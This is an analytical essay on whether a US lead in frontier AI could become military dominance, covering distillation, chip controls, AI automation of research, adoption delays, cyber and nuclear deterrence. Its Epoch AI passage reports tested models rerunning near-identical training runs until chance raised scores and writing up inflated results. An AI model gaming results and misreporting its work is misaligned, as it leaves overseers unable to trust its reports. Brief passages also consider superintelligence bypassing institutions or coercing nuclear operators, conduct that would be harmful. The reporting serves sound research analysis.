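A company can also train its model on a rival model's answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic accuses Chinese labs of creating thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models. An April 2026 White House memorandum described "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" of this kind, according to the Washington Examiner opinion piece *America’s AI edge is trust. China is betting we’ll squander it* (2026). Graylin replies that most or all labs distil one another's models. He doubts that copying explains most Chinese advances, because about half the world's AI researchers were born and educated in China.

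Distillation speeds up diffusion only while the leader lets outsiders use its best models, because a follower needs access to a model to copy its answers. This makes distillation more useful for keeping up with the leader than for overtaking it.

Horowitz expected rivals to turn to theft when a technology was secret. Graylin cites reports that unauthorised people had gained access to Mythos, as well as an accidental leak of the source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Neither amounts to a rival obtaining the model's weights, the theft that worried Aschenbrenner most.

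Staff who change employers can carry knowledge to the leading country or away from it. Wang says higher pay and better access to compute draw many Chinese researchers to the United States, which helps the leader. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, list researchers who return to China among the ways Chinese labs benefit from American work. Horowitz's view that a growing supply of trained people helps AI spread is plausible here, but some of those people strengthen the country that is already ahead.

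### What slows rivals down

The main barrier is access to advanced chips, which the United States restricts through export controls. Anthropic's *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership* (2026) cites an analysis that Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. It also cites an estimate that if the United States tightened its restrictions, it would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. Wang puts the current American advantage at about seven to one.

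The Huawei figures compare two manufacturers, and the gap between the countries is smaller because Chinese companies also use American chips. Anthropic describes two ways around the controls. US prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server company Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their main models in South-East Asian data centres, which is possible because US law covers chip sales but not remote rental.

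Anthropic has a strong interest in this argument. It competes with Chinese companies, says they copy American models, and wants the government to tighten chip controls and act against distillation. It says those policies might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Graylin argues instead that denying chips to China makes it develop alternatives faster. He also has a personal connection to the issue, having spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China.

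Horowitz's main condition for slow diffusion is that computing is expensive, and this seems to be true for the most advanced models. He had thought companies in several other countries might keep up, but according to Anthropic, China is the only country besides the United States with well-funded, highly talented labs trying to build such models.

But the barrier is lower for a company willing to stay a few months behind. Z.ai, the Beijing company that made GLM-5.2, had only $105 million in revenue in 2025, according to CAISI, although it has since raised money on the stock market.

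### The June 2026 access order

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including its own employees. The order applied inside and outside the United States, and a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). To comply, Anthropic shut off both models for every customer, including Americans.

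According to a legal note on Mondaq, Anthropic said the government was worried about a possible way around the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for certain cybersecurity tasks. This explanation comes from the company because the government did not publish the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

Four days later Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model. According to the Washington Examiner piece, Z.ai's shares rose by as much as 48 percent, and Chinese state media contrasted American restrictions with Chinese openness. The order cannot have prompted Z.ai to develop the model, since development takes far longer than four days, but the order may have made the model more attractive to foreign customers.

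GLM-5.2 was a weaker replacement. CAISI compared it with Mythos Preview, which was already two months old. On a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent and Mythos Preview scored 57 percent. On the private software-rewriting test, GLM-5.2 scored 42 and Mythos Preview scored 80. Anthropic's Opus 4.8, which stayed available throughout, also beat GLM-5.2 on both tests.

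In Horowitz's terms, the order turned a commercial product into a restricted one, which slows diffusion. Washington could cut foreigners off from the best American models overnight, but they could still get an open-weight Chinese model that was about six months behind. The Washington Examiner later reported that the United States had lifted the controls.

### Whether the leader could pull away

By the earlier calculation, a lag of six to nine months becomes a 20-year gap in technology only if research goes about 27 to 40 times faster. If the lag is two to three months, as Graylin says, research would have to go 80 to 120 times faster. But if the United States obtained the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic wants, 10 to 20 times faster would be enough.

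Epoch AI has tested whether AI can do a piece of AI research from start to finish. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe giving Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of processor time each to invent a better way to train a model after its initial training. They compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a method people had recently invented in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither AI model had internet access or had seen the paper describing that method.

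Sol's method produced 35 percent of the human method's improvement on a generous reading, and 15 percent once the researchers accounted for how much it slowed training. Sol seems to have copied older techniques to achieve this. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced better scores, and their write-ups made the results look better than they were. A human would therefore have to check everything they produced, which reduces the time saved.

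Newer models that had probably seen the paper during training did better but still did not match its results. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the human method, while Anthropic's Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up. This suggests that these models have difficulty carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them.

The experiment is good evidence that AI could not yet replace human researchers on this kind of project. It covers only one project, though, and AI can speed up researchers without replacing them. Owen and Bye also say that progress has been exceptionally fast, so the result could soon be out of date.

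*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), from the AI evaluation organisation METR, analysed figures that OpenAI published for 13 of its models. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before it receives any further training, so lower is better. OpenAI measured it on a fixed sample of its own code that it kept out of the training data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times faster.

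This could be the early stage of an intelligence explosion, but there are more ordinary explanations. The pseudonymous commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of human research all at once. If so, the fast improvement would end when the backlog ran out. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, doubts that AI assistance explains a recent acceleration at Anthropic, because progress in OpenAI's models had sped up by a similar amount in 2024, when AI agents were not yet good enough to be the cause.

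Loss is also an incomplete measure of ability. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code (Kaplan, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a capability index and o3 scored 149 (Lorica, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, 2026). Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that in December METR suggested a possible reason why two broader capability indexes do not show the same break in trend as OpenAI's loss figures.

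So loss falling seven times faster does not mean research is going seven times faster. Even if it did, a lag of six to nine months would produce a gap of only about three and a half to five and a half years, assuming Chinese research did not speed up too.

Still, the American lead in ability can grow even if the lag in time stays the same. Epoch AI's leading score rose by six points a year before models learned to reason step by step, and by 14 points a year afterwards. A seven-month lag is therefore a gap of 3.5 points at the older pace and about eight at the newer one. In Kokotajlo's example of two accelerating cars, the distance between them likewise grows while the time gap stays the same.

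The lag between products on sale may also be a poor guide to how soon a rival could obtain an AI that speeds up research. tilmanr and Schaeffer divide Chinese capabilities into those China produces itself and those it gets from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and the use of American models. If the American share is large, a company that kept its best research model private would cut off part of its rivals' progress just as its own sped up, and the lag of six to nine months could grow. But if a rival stole that model, the lag could almost disappear.

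## Whether better AI models become military dominance

A lead in AI models has little military value until armed forces can use it. Since 2018, Horowitz has extended the diffusion objection to AGI, mainly by arguing that adoption takes much longer than invention.

### Horowitz and Kahn on AGI

In their Foreign Affairs essay *The Cost of the AGI Delusion*, Horowitz and Kahn (2025) reject the idea that the first country to build AGI would lock everyone else out. They write that AI researchers cannot agree on what AGI is, so nobody knows what would count as reaching it. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, also finds definitions "all over the map". This disagreement is a good reason not to build policy around the word, but it does not show that no threshold exists. An AI that could do all the work of an AI laboratory would matter even if people disagreed about whether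 to call it AGI.

The historical argument is stronger. Volta invented the battery in 1799 and Tesla developed alternating current in the late 1880s, but most homes did not have power outlets until many years later. Nobody captured the world market for electricity or stopped others from improving it. The German engineer Nikolaus Otto invented the modern combustion engine in 1876, but the most prominent early car maker was Ford, an American company that got ahead through better production rather than better engines.

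Horowitz and Kahn fear that the United States could build the best models and still fall behind countries that use AI better. They point to China's plan for widespread use of AI in particular industries by 2027, and to industry surveys in which 88 percent of AI trials never reached production.

Horowitz had made a similar case in ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, a February 2025 interview with Jordan Schneider. Schneider asked him about the idea, which Schneider attributed to Amodei among others, that war will never be the same after one country achieves AGI. Horowitz repeated his 2018 doubt that AGI would arrive all at once, and said that a technical breakthrough is not the same as a government adopting it. He added that he was not saying Amodei was necessarily wrong. The interview is one of the few places in the debate where one side responds to the other by name.

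Horowitz draws his evidence on adoption from his time at the Pentagon. Even in good years, a US military service waits two years between deciding to invest in a technology and getting the money. He helped run Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous weapons. It needed only 0.05 percent of the defence budget, but moving the money took more than 40 briefings to Congress.

### Better models and slow institutions

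Horowitz and Kahn thought superintelligence was probably not imminent, partly because the best models of 2025 still reasoned shallowly and handled unfamiliar problems badly. That description is now out of date because of progress in 2026. In July, for example, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that researchers using the Mythos Preview model had found an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers.

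The claim that adoption is slow could still be true, because a better model does not shorten a budget cycle or build a factory. The evidence is mixed. According to No Priors' *AI and the Future of Warfare* (2026), the Pentagon was deploying generative AI to millions of employees in January 2026, so office software can spread quickly even through a huge bureaucracy. Adoption capacity theory predicts this for a tool that requires little reorganisation.

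New weapons take longer. Shashank Joshi, defence editor of The Economist, said in the ChinaTalk interview that the Royal Air Force did not expect an autonomous fighter aircraft to be viable before 2040. Horowitz suspected that armed forces were underestimating how fast AI would improve, but thought they might be right about how long it takes to design and produce a new aircraft. The defence analyst Paul Scharre told the 80,000 Hours podcast that AI might take several decades to make war too fast for people to follow.

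### Cyber operations and automated factories

A defender of the idea of decisive strategic advantage can reply that these delays come from human organisations, which a superintelligence might bypass through the hacking and robot factories that Aschenbrenner describes. In that case, nobody would have to retrain pilots or persuade Congress to buy aircraft. The history of electricity does not settle whether AI could organise its own adoption, because electricity had no ability to do so.

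Automated factories look like the slower route, because someone has to build the first ones with existing machines and power supplies. The political scientist James Fearon makes a related point in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). He writes that even a brilliant design for a drone swarm requires production lines and thousands of small decisions by people with conflicting aims before an army can use it. But he also thinks the most important military effects of AGI may depend on who uses it to make their arms industry radically more efficient. Horowitz co-edited the collection, which the research organisation RAND commissioned with Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania centre he directs.

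Cyber operations are harder to dismiss. Horowitz said in 2025 that people exaggerate how easily a government can break into a well-defended network whenever it wants. He gave the example of Stuxnet, the malicious software that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme, and said the operation was very hard to pull off. AI has improved a great deal since then. *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a large jump in AI's ability to attack computers.

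Fearon is generally sceptical, but he accepts that if only one country could clear every intruder from its own systems and disable its opponent's command networks, its conventional forces would be much more effective, at least for a while. He does not know whether this is realistic. He expects that if both sides had similar abilities, each would trust its own systems less and might be more reluctant to start a war.

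### The cryptography discoveries of December 2026

A partial test came on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They promptly told the US government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods.

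In one respect this looks like an exclusive advantage, because for a time the US government and two American companies knew about weaknesses that, as far as the public record shows, nobody else did. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Britain's cyber agency learned of the discovery from its American partners through classified channels. A government could try to exploit such knowledge against a rival using a small intelligence unit, without reorganising its army.

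The advantage also looks fragile, because two companies made such discoveries independently in recent months. The companies acknowledged this, writing that "American labs are not the only research labs". But both are American and have similar resources, so their success does not show that a Chinese laboratory has found the same thing. They did not say that they had found the same weaknesses, and they are withholding the exact dates, so outsiders cannot tell how far apart the discoveries were. If Chinese models are six to nine months behind, the United States might have had the knowledge to itself for about that long.

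The slow adoption that Horowitz expects to hold back the leader could help it here, because its victims would also be slow to protect themselves. Replacement standards without these weaknesses already exist, but Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems to them only in the first half of 2027, even after bringing that schedule forward by years. Most organisations will probably take longer. An attacker can use a weakness as soon as it has a working method, while the defender has to replace software and equipment everywhere.

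In this case the US government gave up part of any advantage it had. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency publicly called for faster upgrades on 2 December and that eight large technology companies supported the call. Americans rely on the same internet as everyone else, so secrecy would have left them exposed too. The two companies also say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public, so these weaknesses are far from a means of disarming a country.

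### What happened in the Industrial Revolution

Countries can become dominant through a general-purpose technology even though such technologies spread, as happened in the Industrial Revolution. By Scharre's figures, Europe, China and India had comparable shares of world manufacturing in 1790, but by 1900 Europe had 62 percent and China had six. Steam power and mechanised production had many uses and did eventually spread, but by then Europe was manufacturing about ten times as much as China.

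Europe was divided into rival states, however, and although Britain industrialised first, it never controlled France or Germany. Industrial technology spread between neighbours too quickly for a single country to win, but it reached other regions slowly enough that several European countries came to dominate much of the world. That dominance took 110 years to develop. If AI made the whole process ten times faster, including building factories and training workers, a similar gap could open in 11 years.

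Horowitz does not make the simple inference himself. In the ChinaTalk interview he said that general-purpose technologies affect national power directly, through what armed forces can do with them, and indirectly, through economic growth that pays for those forces.

Jeffrey Ding, who co-wrote *Engines of Power*, argues that power goes to the states that spread a general-purpose technology most widely through their own economies, even if they did not invent it. This supports Horowitz and Kahn's advice to concentrate on adoption. But it means that diffusion need not keep countries equal, since one country may be much better than its rivals at spreading the technology.

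The route to power that Ding describes is slow, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a lead of a year or two would be decisive. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also expect AI's effects to depend on long-term diffusion rather than sudden breakthroughs.

### Cheap drones in Ukraine and Iran

In recent wars, AI has helped some weaker forces withstand stronger opponents. Joshi said in the ChinaTalk interview that an average Ukrainian pilot steering an attack drone by video hit the target perhaps 15 to 20 percent of the time, while a highly trained one managed up to 75 percent. Jamming often cut the pilot's signal near the target. With software that recognises the target and steers the last part of the flight, pilots hit more than 80 percent of the time after about half an hour's training. An average pilot would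 therefore need little more than one drone per hit instead of five to seven.

Horowitz calls the combination of accuracy and large numbers "precise mass". In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Are We Ready?*, he said fighting in Ukraine, in the Red Sea, and in Israel and Iran showed that the character of war had changed. Scharre argued in a 2026 essay on the Iran conflict that drones and AI are narrowing the gaps between militaries.

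These wars support Horowitz's 2018 scenario in which military AI resembles commercial AI and spreads quickly. Joshi noted that Ukraine's drone supply chain was still full of Chinese parts. But the software is narrow AI on cheap hardware, so its spread is weak evidence about who would benefit from a superintelligence that runs in enormous data centres. Early adopters can also make gains before others catch up. Fearon gives the example of Azerbaijan, whose early use of drones helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh.

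### Nuclear deterrence

A country that could defeat every conventional army would still not control the world if a rival could destroy its cities. Aschenbrenner's case therefore depends heavily on his claim that the country leading in AI could probably disarm a nuclear power. It would have to remove the rival's second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a first attack. Fearon thinks AGI is unlikely to make this possible. He cites Aschenbrenner as someone who expects AI to matter as much as nuclear weapons did, but he does not address Aschenbrenner's argument step by step.

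Fearon points out that a nuclear-armed state can destroy an enemy's cities without defeating its army first. North Korea has a tiny economy and 7 percent of the population of the United States, but its nuclear weapons make it fairly safe from invasion. Even huge economic growth from AGI would not change that. To dominate a nuclear-armed rival, the leader in AI would need to destroy the rival's weapons before they could be used or build a nearly perfect defence against them.

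In a disarming attack, the attacker would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stockpiles, and destroy them all at almost the same time. Nobody could test the whole operation beforehand. Suppose a rival has 100 weapons and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker destroys all 100 only about 37 percent of the time. Even at 99.9 percent each, at least one weapon survives in almost one attack out of ten. Real failures would often have a common cause, which could make the odds worse, since one software fault might ruin the whole attack, or better, since one successful intrusion might disable every launcher.

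Fearon thinks a nearly perfect defence is even less likely. A rival can add decoys and missiles that change course, or deliver bombs in other ways. Russia has worked on Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences. A desperate state might smuggle bombs into its enemy's territory. Fearon recommends isolating nuclear command systems more strictly from outside networks to protect them from hacking. He admits he has no answer if AGI could brainwash or blackmail the people who operate them.

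His argument shows why a government would struggle to be confident of success, and that may be enough for deterrence. It does not prove that a superintelligence would fail. It also assumes that the rival has time to build decoys, new submarines or better hiding places. If the leader's weapons research went ten times faster than its rival's, the rival might not have enough time. Nuclear weapons also protect only the countries that have them, and perhaps their allies, so a leader could dominate many other countries without having Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage.

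Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, has similar doubts about disarming attacks. Even if AI could locate a mobile launcher, the information would have to reach a weapon and the weapon would have to reach the launcher, which might have moved by then. Tracking submarines would require AI, a very large number of sensors, and better batteries and electronics. But Horowitz says he is writing about algorithms for specific tasks rather than AGI, so the article does not answer Aschenbrenner.

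Horowitz allows that the danger would grow if AI and related technologies advanced faster than most experts assume. To show how far experts disagree, he cites a 2017 survey in which the average respondent expected it to take about 45 years before AI can do mathematical research. The cryptographic discoveries suggest that this estimate was far too long. Progress in mathematics does not by itself produce better batteries or underwater sensors, but Horowitz said in the ChinaTalk interview that AGI might lead to new ways of countering submarines.

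Horowitz's main argument is that a state confident in its second-strike capability has little reason to take risks with AI in its nuclear forces. A state that fears a very fast attack on its leaders might decide to launch as soon as it detects incoming missiles, or let commanders fire without further orders. In an interview for Texas National Security Review's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026), he said he worried much more about North Korea than about the United States.

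A leader that was close to being able to disarm its rivals could therefore make nuclear war more likely before it gained control over them. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND collection, warns that a rival might attack first just because it believed such a capability was near. Horowitz doubts that AGI alone would start a war. He told ChinaTalk that the attacker would have to be almost certain both that it could never catch up and that AGI would probably cancel its nuclear deterrent. A government with even slight doubts might prefer to wait, because the country it attacked could still retaliate.
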